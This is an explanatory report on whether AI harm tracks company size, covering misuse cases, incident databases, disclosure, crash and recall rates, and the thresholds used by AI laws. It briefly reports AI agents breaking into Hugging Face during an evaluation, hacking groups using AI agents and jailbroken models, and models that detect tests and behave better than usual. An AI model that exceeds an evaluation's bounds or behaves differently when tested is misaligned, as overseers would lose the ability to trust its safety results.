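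### Grok, "nudify" sites and a drug-discovery company

Laboratory tests can't show what happens when a product reaches the public. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot made by X's owner, xAI, to edit photographs of real women and children to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted many of the results publicly, often in reply to the person in the photograph. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 of Grok's images that it had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children.

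xAI was worth about $250 billion when it merged with SpaceX a few weeks later, so it could have afforded better safeguards. Nor did the abuse require an especially capable model, since other large developers offered image editors of similar quality. They had stricter rules, though some users got round those too. What set Grok apart was that it combined weak restrictions with a huge audience, because anyone on X could request an image and publish it in the same place. xAI then limited image generation on X to paying subscribers and said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. These were changes to price, account checks and safeguards, and the company could have made them before launch.

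Very small businesses cause the same kind of harm, and a search for dangerous AI companies by valuation would miss them. "Nudify" services turn ordinary photos of people into fake nude images, and many rely on open-weight image models. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, studied 85 of these websites in 2025. Together they had an average of 18.5 million visitors a month and may have earned up to $36 million a year, an average of about $420,000 per site.

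xAI can restrict Grok's harmful uses and keep its many innocent ones, but these nudify websites have nothing to sell except the harmful use. Better safeguards therefore won't solve the problem, and governments have to go after the operators or the companies that serve them, many of which are large. Indicator found that 62 of the 85 sites used Amazon or Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, for hosting or content delivery, and 54 let visitors sign in with a Google account. These three companies didn't build the tools, but they could make the sites harder to run by withdrawing those services.

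An experiment at a drug-discovery company shows that a small developer with little data can also create a much more severe risk. The company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, uses AI to search for new medicines and screen out molecules that are likely to be toxic. For a conference on chemical and biological threats, its researchers examined what would happen if someone used the software to seek toxicity instead. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022), in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, report that in less than six hours the software proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including a known nerve agent.

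The software had learned from public databases of molecules, which are tiny compared with the text used to train a chatbot. It was dangerous because the data covered exactly the subject needed for misuse. The company would have ranked near the bottom of any list of AI risks based on number of employees, valuation or volume of data.

The researchers made none of the molecules, and some of the predictions were probably wrong. Anyone who wanted to use such a list would still need to obtain the ingredients and make the chemical safely and without attracting police attention. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how little it takes to build a harmful tool than of how likely an attack is.

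### Which tools attackers choose

Criminals don't necessarily choose the most capable model. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new type of attack.

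Cheap open models attract criminals because nobody monitors their use and there is no account to lose. Resold access gives the buyer a better model and hides the buyer's identity, but the developer may notice and cut it off. Demand for resold access shows that criminals still want the largest companies' models for some purposes and will pay to get around the account checks.

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant, Jason Baker, who says that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2. CAISI, however, found that the model resisted public jailbreaks fairly well. The hackers may have had better methods, or they may have been boasting. Forum posts are evidence of interest in a tool, but not of how often anyone uses it successfully.

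AI companies' own reports contain more detail about actual attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. The AI carried out most of the attacks itself, and few models at the time could work through such a long series of steps with little help.

Simpler tasks need a much less capable model. Google reported the same month that APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, had used malware against Ukraine that got its instructions from Qwen2.5-Coder, a free open-weight model from Alibaba. With 32 billion parameters, it was far smaller than the leading models of the day. A government-backed group could presumably have obtained a better model, but didn't need one.

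Some attackers use several companies' models. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks since early 2024. It has described groups that used ChatGPT for one part of an operation and other companies' models for the rest. If one company's model refuses a request, the attacker may simply turn to another's, which limits how much misuse even a careful company can prevent alone.

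Published misuse reports are a poor basis for ranking companies. A developer can report misuse only if it runs the service, looks for misuse and finds it, and it must then decide to publish. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 customers who are committing fraud. One has a large investigations team, catches 300 of them and publishes a report. The other has two investigators, catches ten and publishes nothing. Anyone who counted published cases would conclude that only the more careful company had a problem.

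The bias probably makes large closed developers look worse than small or open ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the staff to investigate misuse, and they run the services where the evidence is. Open-weight developers lack that evidence. For example, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, not Alibaba, discovered the Russian malware that used Alibaba's model, after it had reached its targets.

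## Do larger companies cause more harm, or only more reported harm?

A company that looks for misuse and publishes what it finds can seem worse than one that does neither. Records of AI harm in general have a similar flaw. Several public databases collect AI incidents, from car crashes to wrongful arrests, and large companies appear in them far more often than small ones. Large companies may be more dangerous, but they also have more users, and journalists watch them more closely.

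### What 9,001 incidents show

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three of these databases. Two of them, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, rely on people to submit and check reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the third, which groups news stories automatically. The researchers removed duplicates and stories in which AI had caused no harm, leaving 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. They counted each event or continuing episode, together with any lawsuits that followed, as one incident.

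Two Claude language models then labelled the incidents by the kind of harm, who suffered it, and which organisations had provided or deployed the system. There were 24 kinds of harm, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and fraud. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model's labels agreed closely with a person's, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

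Allmendinger and colleagues wanted to find out whether companies had warned investors about these harms. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, must disclose any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies and used the same labels to match warnings with incidents. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent, Alphabet, had warned investors about harmful content from AI, so this incident counted as disclosed. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, but Alphabet's filings contained no warning about that kind of harm.

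Most of the incidents dropped out before the comparison:

| Stage | Incidents |
|---|---|
| All recorded incidents | 9,001 |
| Involved at least one SEC-registered company | 2,230 |
| Had filings from before and after the incident | 1,901 |

Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for 76% of the 1,901 matched incidents, or about 290 each. The other 140 companies averaged about three. But only a fifth of the 9,001 incidents were matched, so the five companies' share of the total is about 16%, not counting any unmatched incidents that involved them.

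Three-quarters of the incidents involved no SEC-registered company, though some involved very large private ones. OpenAI, a private company, was involved in more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. TikTok, Anthropic and X were the next most frequent among private companies. Changes to US law in 2012 let large private firms avoid public reporting, and *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, by Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, argues for reversing those changes.

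Other incidents involved no identifiable company. Of the 3,828 incidents of misuse and other malicious acts, 1,706 had no named provider or deployer. The victim of a deepfake scam, for instance, usually can't tell which program made the video. Misuse therefore makes up 43% of all the incidents but only 8% of the matched ones, so counting incidents by company is least informative about one of the most common types of harm.

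Even among the largest companies, the number of incidents didn't follow valuation. Amazon had 150 matched incidents and Apple had 72, although Apple was worth more for most of the period. Amazon's warehouses, where machines work alongside people, may explain part of the difference.

### Who writes the records

Incident databases depend on press reports and on the few people who submit them. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined two of these databases as they stood in May 2024. Four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and its most common sources were British and American outlets, led by the Guardian. In the AIAAIC Repository, 47% of the incidents came from the United States, 6% from China and 2% from India.

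India has about four times as many people as the United States, so these percentages probably reflect where submitters get their news more than where AI does harm. A strange answer from a Google chatbot can make headlines around the world. If a small Indian lender's software wrongly rejects thousands of loan applications, nobody might notice, or a local newspaper might cover it in a language none of the regular submitters read.

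A few editors' interests can also make a small company prominent in incident data. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, a product that locates gunfire from sound recordings. They suggest this cluster may exist partly because a small team of editors submitted many of the reports. One prolific submitter told them about searching for more articles on an incident until nothing new turned up or time ran out.

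Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 matched incidents, or 1.7%. Reporting to the two databases that Agarwal and Nene examined is voluntary. The US government tracks aircraft incidents and medical device failures, but it had no such system for AI in December 2025, when the non-profit Future Society was campaigning for one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025).

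These biases mostly exaggerate large companies' share of the harm, but at least one understates it. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), a study of 499 incidents, points out that the databases define an incident as a single event, so they seldom record harms that build up over months or years, such as environmental damage or a gradual loss of critical thinking. If heavy use of chatbots does make people worse at thinking for themselves, most of that harm would come from the chatbots with the most users, but their developers' incident counts would hardly change.

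### Harm too small for investors to care about

One reason to prefer SEC filings to newspapers as a source is that companies can face legal liability if they mislead investors. But companies only have to disclose what matters to investors, and that depends on company size. Suppose a faulty AI product costs its maker $20 million in compensation. Investors would certainly want to know if the company's annual revenue were $100 million, because the compensation would be 20% of it, but at a company with annual revenue of $400 billion it would be only 0.005%.

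For half of the matched incidents, the company did not disclose that kind of harm either before the incident or in its next filing. Amazon had disclosed the relevant kind of harm before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of its 72. In 2018, for example, a machine in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent and injured workers, but Amazon didn't mention that kind of failure in its filings from before and after the accident. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident may not be important enough for a company this large to disclose, especially if AI isn't its main business.

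Tesla is also a very large company, yet it had disclosed the relevant kind of harm before 93% of its incidents. Many of these were crashes involving its driver-assistance features, which are part of the product it sells. A harm's connection to a company's main business may therefore affect disclosure more than the company's size does. Disclosure also varies with who suffers the harm. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation. Harms of this kind rarely give any one person grounds to sue.

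Small companies also disclose little, probably for other reasons. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) examined the annual reports of UK companies. About 71% of reports from companies on London's main stock market mentioned AI, compared with 37% on its market for smaller companies, and the gap was wider for reports that described AI as a risk. They attribute this to lighter rules on the smaller companies' market and to differences in size and in resources for governance. Across companies of all sizes, they found only five passages, in four reports, that described actual incidents caused by AI.

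A long list of AI risks in a company's filings is also weak evidence that its own systems have caused harm. Allmendinger and colleagues identified 972 cases in which a company began disclosing a kind of AI harm. Only 6% of these disclosures came within a year of a similar incident at the same company. Most of the 972 (94%) came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT had made people more aware of AI. Companies seem to have been responding more to general concern about AI than to their own incidents.

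### Which incidents draw a response

Public reaction is no better as a measure of harm, because it depends on who was hurt and whether anyone knows whom to blame. Richards and colleagues studied 962 entries in the AI Incident Database, whose editors had begun tagging official responses from the companies involved. The editors had tagged 163 reports about 48 incidents, but only five of these reports were official responses. The others mostly contained remarks that journalists had obtained from a company, or reactions from victims, parents and politicians.

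| Who was responsible | Share of all incidents | Share of incidents with a tagged response |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation developed and deployed the system | 45% | 33% |
| Nobody knows who developed or deployed it | 9% | 29% |

The second column has only 48 incidents, so the fall from 45% to 33% could easily be chance. It is therefore weak evidence that large technology companies, which were involved in 68% of the incidents in the first row, answer for their mistakes less often than others do. The rise from 9% to 29% is too large to attribute to chance. About 80% of the incidents with no known developer or deployer involved deepfakes, and victims who had nobody to sue turned to their schools, the police and lawmakers. For example, after students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of their classmates, the state committed to drafting a new law.

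When a company does respond to an incident, its response may depend on who was harmed. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay sent racist messages to users in 2016, but opened a formal investigation within a month when a later AI product harmed another organisation. Richards and colleagues call the evidence for this pattern tentative. If it holds, there will be less public information about incidents that harm users than about those that harm other organisations.

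### From counts to rates

Large companies clearly have more recorded incidents, but that doesn't show that their products are more dangerous to use. For that, the count has to be divided by exposure, and the answer can depend on how one measures exposure. Here is an invented example:

| | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 200 | 10 |
| Users | 1 billion | 1 million |
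| **Recorded incidents per million users** | **0.2** | **10** |
| Tasks per user | 10 | 1,000 |
| **Recorded incidents per billion tasks** | **20** | **10** |
| Share of incidents that anyone records | 50% | 5% |
| **Actual incidents per billion tasks** | **40** | **200** |

The large company looks 20 times worse by number of reported incidents, but the small company looks 50 times worse per user. If the small company sells to businesses whose staff use its product all day, the number of tasks may be a fairer measure of exposure, and the large company looks twice as bad per task. But if journalists notice half of the large company's incidents and only a twentieth of the small one's, the small company is five times as dangerous per task. Nobody knows the values in the last few rows for any real AI developer.

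The number of users is also a weak measure of how many people a product could harm. Li and colleagues found that most incidents involving generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video, hurt someone other than the user. When a fraudster clones a stranger's voice, the victim may never have used an AI product. And the fraudster counts as one user whether he makes one fake recording or ten thousand.

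Tesla and Cruise, the driverless taxi company that General Motors owned, show how much exposure can matter. By May 2024, the AI Incident Database had 39 incidents with Tesla as the deployer and 12 with Cruise. Tesla had sold millions of cars, while Cruise had about 950 when it recalled the software in its whole fleet after an accident in October 2023. Cruise therefore had far more incidents per vehicle, although its taxis spent more of the day on the road, had no human driver to prevent a crash, and attracted a lot of reporters.

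### Driverless cars

Driverless taxis are one of the few AI products for which outsiders can calculate a proper harm rate. US rules require their operators to report every crash in which someone claims an injury. One operator, Waymo, also publishes how far its cars have travelled with nobody at the wheel, which was 271.3 million miles by June 2026. Waymo belongs to Alphabet, the company with the most incidents in the study by Allmendinger and colleagues. The table gives Waymo's own analysis of crashes that caused any injury, whoever was at fault.

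| Area | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers: injury crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The human rate is harder to establish than Waymo's because drivers don't report every crash to the police. Waymo raised the human rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the difference about 74%. Waymo also adjusted the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and left freeways out of the comparison.

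An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group that insurers fund, supports the main finding. It covered about 50 million driverless miles in four cities. Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police was 68% lower than that of human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Results varied more by city, with 35% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

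None of this shows whether large operators are safer than small ones, because IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo. No other operator's mileage was available (Carrier Management, 2026). Waymo's cars seem much safer than human drivers, but a smaller rival's cars might be even safer, or much less safe. The rate also covers only driving, not Alphabet's chatbot or search engine.

### Medical devices

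*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to comparing companies by size. It examined all 950 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared for sale by November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, some repeatedly, for a total of 182 recalls. The most common reason was a wrong diagnosis or measurement. The study compared publicly traded companies with private ones.

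| | Public companies | Private companies |
|---|---|---|
| Share of devices | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| Share of recalls | 91.8% | 8.2% |
| Share of recalled units | 98.7% | 1.3% |

Public companies had about 33 recalls per 100 devices, while private companies had about three. A few devices with many recalls widen this gap, so Lee and colleagues also compared the odds that a device had any recall at all. After they adjusted for the device's medical specialty, when it was cleared and whether the manufacturer had reported testing it on clinical data, the odds were 5.9 times as high for public companies. The true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4 to 14.6, but even 2.4 would be a substantial difference.

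Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch products too quickly. Higher sales are another possible explanation, because the study measures recalls per device model. A scanner in 2,000 hospitals counts the same as one in 20, although doctors have 100 times as many chances to find a fault in the first. A company with more staff to investigate complaints may also find more faults and recall more devices, which protects patients. Recalls per patient would be a better measure of danger, but the study had no data on how often hospitals used each device.

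Some listed companies are tiny, so a public company isn't necessarily a large one. Among recalled devices, 97% of those from smaller public companies had no reported clinical testing, compared with 78% from established public companies and 40% from private ones. Ranking companies by size alone would miss that the smaller public companies did worst on this measure.

Evidence is mixed on whether clinical testing predicts recalls better than the type of company does. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported testing. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) followed 903 devices until August 2024, and 43 were recalled. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had a recall rate 39% higher than those with published studies, but the range of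 uncertainty included no difference.

### Frequency and severity

An incident rate still gives every incident equal weight. The recall figures imply that the average recall by a public company covered almost seven times as many units as one by a private company, so a successful company's mistakes can be larger as well as more frequent. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. An incident database would normally count that as one event, just as it would count a chatbot insulting one user, though the break-in could easily outweigh hundreds of minor incidents at small companies.

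The databases contain too little information to correct for this. Agarwal and Nene found it hard to judge an incident's severity from the details in either of the two databases they examined. Li and colleagues had the same problem with a case in which a person had a dog put down on a chatbot's advice. The record didn't show whether the advice was wrong, so they assumed it was, as they did whenever they couldn't tell how much harm had occurred.

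Rare disasters are a further problem, because a company's past record may contain none. Suppose one company has 1,000 incidents a year that cost $10,000 each, a total of $10 million. Another has no minor incidents, but each year it has a 1% chance of causing a $5 billion disaster. Its expected harm is $50 million a year, five times as much. Yet it has about a 90% chance (0.99^10) of going ten years without a disaster, in which case its record would show no incidents and the first company's would show 10,000.

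## Why do laws use size thresholds, and what can be checked instead?

A company that could cause a disaster may have no record of harmful incidents, so regulators need another basis for deciding which companies to examine. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all use measures of size, though none uses valuation. Their rules apply to companies that train models with a great deal of computing power, and the three states impose the heaviest duties only on companies with high revenue.

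### What the rules measure

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets one threshold for computation and another for revenue. A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP). It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The table shows the main duties in the enacted text, taken from *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

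| Duty or penalty | All frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of each new model's risk assessments | No | Yes |
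| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Fines of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes incident reporting as a duty of large developers, but the enacted text of SB 53 applies it to every frontier developer. The clause on fines covers only large developers, so smaller ones face no fine under the law for ignoring their duties.

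SB 53 deals only with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. California's lawmakers therefore didn't choose the law's size thresholds to predict ordinary fraud, privacy breaches or car crashes, and it would be unfair to judge the thresholds by how well they predict those harms.

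New York's RAISE Act originally covered companies that spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Lawmakers then replaced this spending test with California's $500 million revenue test. They also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

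The change from spending to revenue matters for companies that have raised a lot of money but sell little. For example, if Safe Superintelligence trains a model above the compute threshold, it will have only the lighter duties until its sales grow, even though it has raised $7 billion. Under New York's original test, it would probably have had the stricter duties.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law whose definitions and thresholds closely match those of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Congress could still override all three laws. A bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would set aside state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

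The European Union's AI Act sets a compute threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the version dated July 27, 2026, presumes that a model trained with more compute than this has "high impact capabilities", which places it in a stricter category for models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 52* requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks and allows them to argue that their model doesn't belong in that category.

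The Commission can also put a model below the threshold into the stricter category. Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists seven factors it must weigh together, including the number of parameters, test results, the number of registered users and "the quality or size of the data set", which it may measure in tokens. The annex is the only part of the four laws that treats data volume as a possible sign of danger, and it sets no minimum number of tokens.

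The annex does set a threshold for business customers. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to it. This threshold measures exposure, so a weak model with many customers could meet it. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) examined this use of reach for the Commission's research centre in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*.

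European fines also increase with company size. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million since August 2, 2026. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, its fine could be about $2 billion. California can fine it up to $1 million per violation, which equals about eight minutes of revenue at the same rate.

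### Which companies they cover

Many developers don't publish their training compute, so it is hard to compile a definitive list of the models above each threshold. Epoch AI's estimates give a rough idea. On the table's scale, the EU's threshold is 10 and the states' is 100.

| Model | Estimated compute (trillion trillion FLOP) | Above the EU threshold | Above the states' threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
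| Grok 4 | 500 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 66 | Yes | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4 | 21 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 | No | No |

Kimi K2.5 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's capability index, but only GPT-4 exceeds the EU's training-compute threshold. Models trained with more compute are generally more capable, but a fixed threshold doesn't adjust as developers get more capability from the same compute.

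Estimates like these are also why older sources differ on which models qualify. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote that outside analysts thought only a few models were above California's threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released that August, is below it. Both could be right, because OpenAI had other models, and a company needs only one model above the threshold to count as a frontier developer.

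Singer and Phillips-Robins expected other major developers to cross the threshold soon. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI are all far above the revenue threshold and have probably all trained a large enough model by now. Investors valued Z.ai at $65 billion in July, but its 2025 revenue was only $105 million, so it would escape the heavier duties in 2026 even if one of its models passed the compute threshold.

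A very large company can also fall outside these laws if it uses other developers' models. Under New York's RAISE Act, companies that only use, host or build on someone else's model are not frontier developers (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). A bank with revenue of $100 billion could offer every customer a chatbot built on another developer's model without having any duties under the act.

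### Regulating the company instead of the model

Some critics think a model's training compute is the wrong thing to measure. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that rules for severe AI risks should apply to the large businesses that develop the most advanced systems. A company might come under the rules when its annual spending on AI research or computing passes a certain amount. US law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, partly because their products change too quickly to regulate one by one.

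One major criticism of compute thresholds is that technical progress makes them outdated. California's SB 1047 set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. In September 2024, shortly before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, OpenAI released its reasoning model o1. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at mathematics and programming, although it almost certainly used too little training compute to fall under the bill. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold also eventually covers ordinary models, which distracts regulators from the most dangerous ones.

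Training compute is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include failed training runs or the work of generating synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 70 trillion trillion FLOP for its main training run, 20 for reinforcement learning and 20 to generate training text with another model. The total is 110 if the synthetic text counts, which is above the states' threshold of 100, and 90 if it doesn't. The EU counts synthetic data, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111*. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but doesn't mention synthetic data. A company could use that uncertainty to stay just below the threshold.

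Some risks don't come from any single model. A company might fail to protect its research secrets, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. A company might also use an unreleased model to automate its research, and the resulting discoveries could let it build a powerful new model that needs much less compute. Rules for the whole company can cover all of these risks, including those that rules for particular models may miss.

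Spending is still a proxy. It would miss a company that cheaply reproduces what a richer rival has achieved, and a company could try to disguise its research budget as something else. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal concerns only the new risks from the most advanced systems, which they think five to ten US companies are building. They don't claim that company rules should replace all others.

SB 53 combines both approaches, since most of its requirements apply only to companies that pass a compute test and a revenue test. It followed *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned from a group of experts after his veto. The experts compared four kinds of threshold. They were sceptical of general measures of company size, because a young company with few employees can build a very capable model. They considered compute the most attractive measure of cost but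 thought it worked best in combination with others. Here is how the four kinds compare on two practical points:

| Kind of threshold | Example | When the developer knows the result | Whether outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Revenue | Before training | Yes, if the company publishes its accounts |
| Cost | Training compute | Roughly, before training | Only by estimating it |
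| Model | Score on a test of dangerous skills | During or after training | Yes, if they have access to the model |
| Impact | Number of users | After release | Partly |

Test scores and user numbers are better indicators of danger than revenue is, but they become available later. A law that applied only once a model had millions of users couldn't make its developer test it before release. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to change the law's definitions. The department must consider how early a company can tell whether the law applies to it, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Accuracy in predicting harm isn't among the listed considerations, though the reviews are meant to keep the definitions up to date with technology.

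### Whether a threshold has to predict danger

One objection to size thresholds is that a company's low revenue doesn't make its model any safer. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that DeepSeek's models were below California's compute threshold even though US government testers had found them far easier to jailbreak and hijack than American models. California's legislature also found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

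Defenders of thresholds can reply that a threshold only decides which companies must be examined. Many health services invite people over a certain age for cancer screening. Most of the people invited may be healthy, and some younger people have cancer, but the services use age because doctors don't yet know who is ill. Regulators also don't know in advance which AI companies are dangerous. Examinations also cost money, and a small company would find it harder to pay for the lawyers and testers.

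A threshold can be useful and still misclassify many developers. Suppose that five of 20 developers exceed the threshold and that four of the 20 are risky.

| | Risky | Not risky | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Below the threshold | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| Total | 4 | 16 | 20 |

The rule misses half the risky companies, and only two of the five companies it covers are risky. Five companies picked at random would include one risky company on average, so the rule finds twice as many. But this is weak evidence that the rule is better than chance, because a random selection would include two or more risky companies about a quarter of the time.

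The table treats every risky company as equally dangerous. Suppose the regulator can also estimate the harm each would cause in an average year, in millions of dollars. Of the four risky companies, A and B are above the threshold, and C and D are below it.

| Assumption | A | B | C | D | Share of harm above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm follows size | 500 | 500 | 20 | 20 | 96% |
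| C releases a dangerous open-weight model | 500 | 500 | 2,000 | 20 | 33% |

The threshold misses half the risky companies, but it still catches most of the harm if larger companies cause more of it. If Company C releases a dangerous model that anyone can download, however, it misses two-thirds of the harm.

The best threshold also depends on the cost of an examination. Suppose an examination costs $10 million a year and halves a risky company's expected harm. Examining the five companies above the threshold costs $50 million and prevents $500 million of harm. Examining the other 15 costs another $150 million and prevents only $20 million of harm if C is as harmless as its size suggests, but about $1 billion if C releases the dangerous model. A regulator who doesn't know which is true might start with a cheap check of all 20 companies and save the expensive examination for those whose models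 do badly on it.

Current state laws demand relatively little of the companies they cover, so including a harmless one does limited damage. A law that required a licence before training would do far more damage to such a company. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

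Doctors learn about cancer in people too young for routine screening because those people eventually come to them with symptoms, but an AI company below a size threshold may have no duty to report anything. SB 53 encourages developers to report serious incidents involving smaller models but doesn't require it. If a regulator sees reports only from large companies, it can't use them to find out whether small ones are more dangerous. The EU's power to designate individual models partly solves this, provided that officials hear about a dangerous model in time.

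### What to check directly

Once regulators, customers or researchers have decided to look at a company, they can check much of what they want to know instead of relying on its size. Some of these checks require legal powers or the company's cooperation.

| What to check | What it reveals | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent model tests | Dangerous abilities and how easily the safeguards fail | Anyone, for a public model; invited testers and the EU's AI Office, before release |
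| Security | How hard it would be to steal the model or its users' data | The company, testers it hires and some regulators |
| Release decisions | Who can use the model and whether the company can withdraw it | Anyone, though the reasons are often private |
| Who can halt a launch | Whether anyone can put safety ahead of a deadline | Insiders, auditors and regulators who can demand documents |
| Harm per use | How dangerous the product has been in practice | Usually only the company, which knows how much people use it |
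| Outside audits | Whether the company does what it claims | The auditor, and the public if the findings are published |

### Tests, security and releases

Independent tests measure a model's behaviour more directly than anything else in the table, but their results depend on choices that outsiders rarely see, such as the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt to get help with a weapon has a 3% chance of success. A tester who makes 20 attempts has a 54% chance of seeing none succeed, while one who makes 200 has about a 0.2% chance. If neither sees a success, both could truthfully report that they tested the safeguards and found no problem.

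In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that choices about when to stop testing and what counts as safe are missing from AI regulation. The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, can demand documents, run its own tests and ask for corrections, but companies don't have to disclose these choices as decisions. She proposes a public classification that would make these choices visible without telling companies what to choose.

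On August 24, 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing. Even a regulator's own test can mislead if the company later changes the model or its filters, or if the model detects the test and behaves better than usual.

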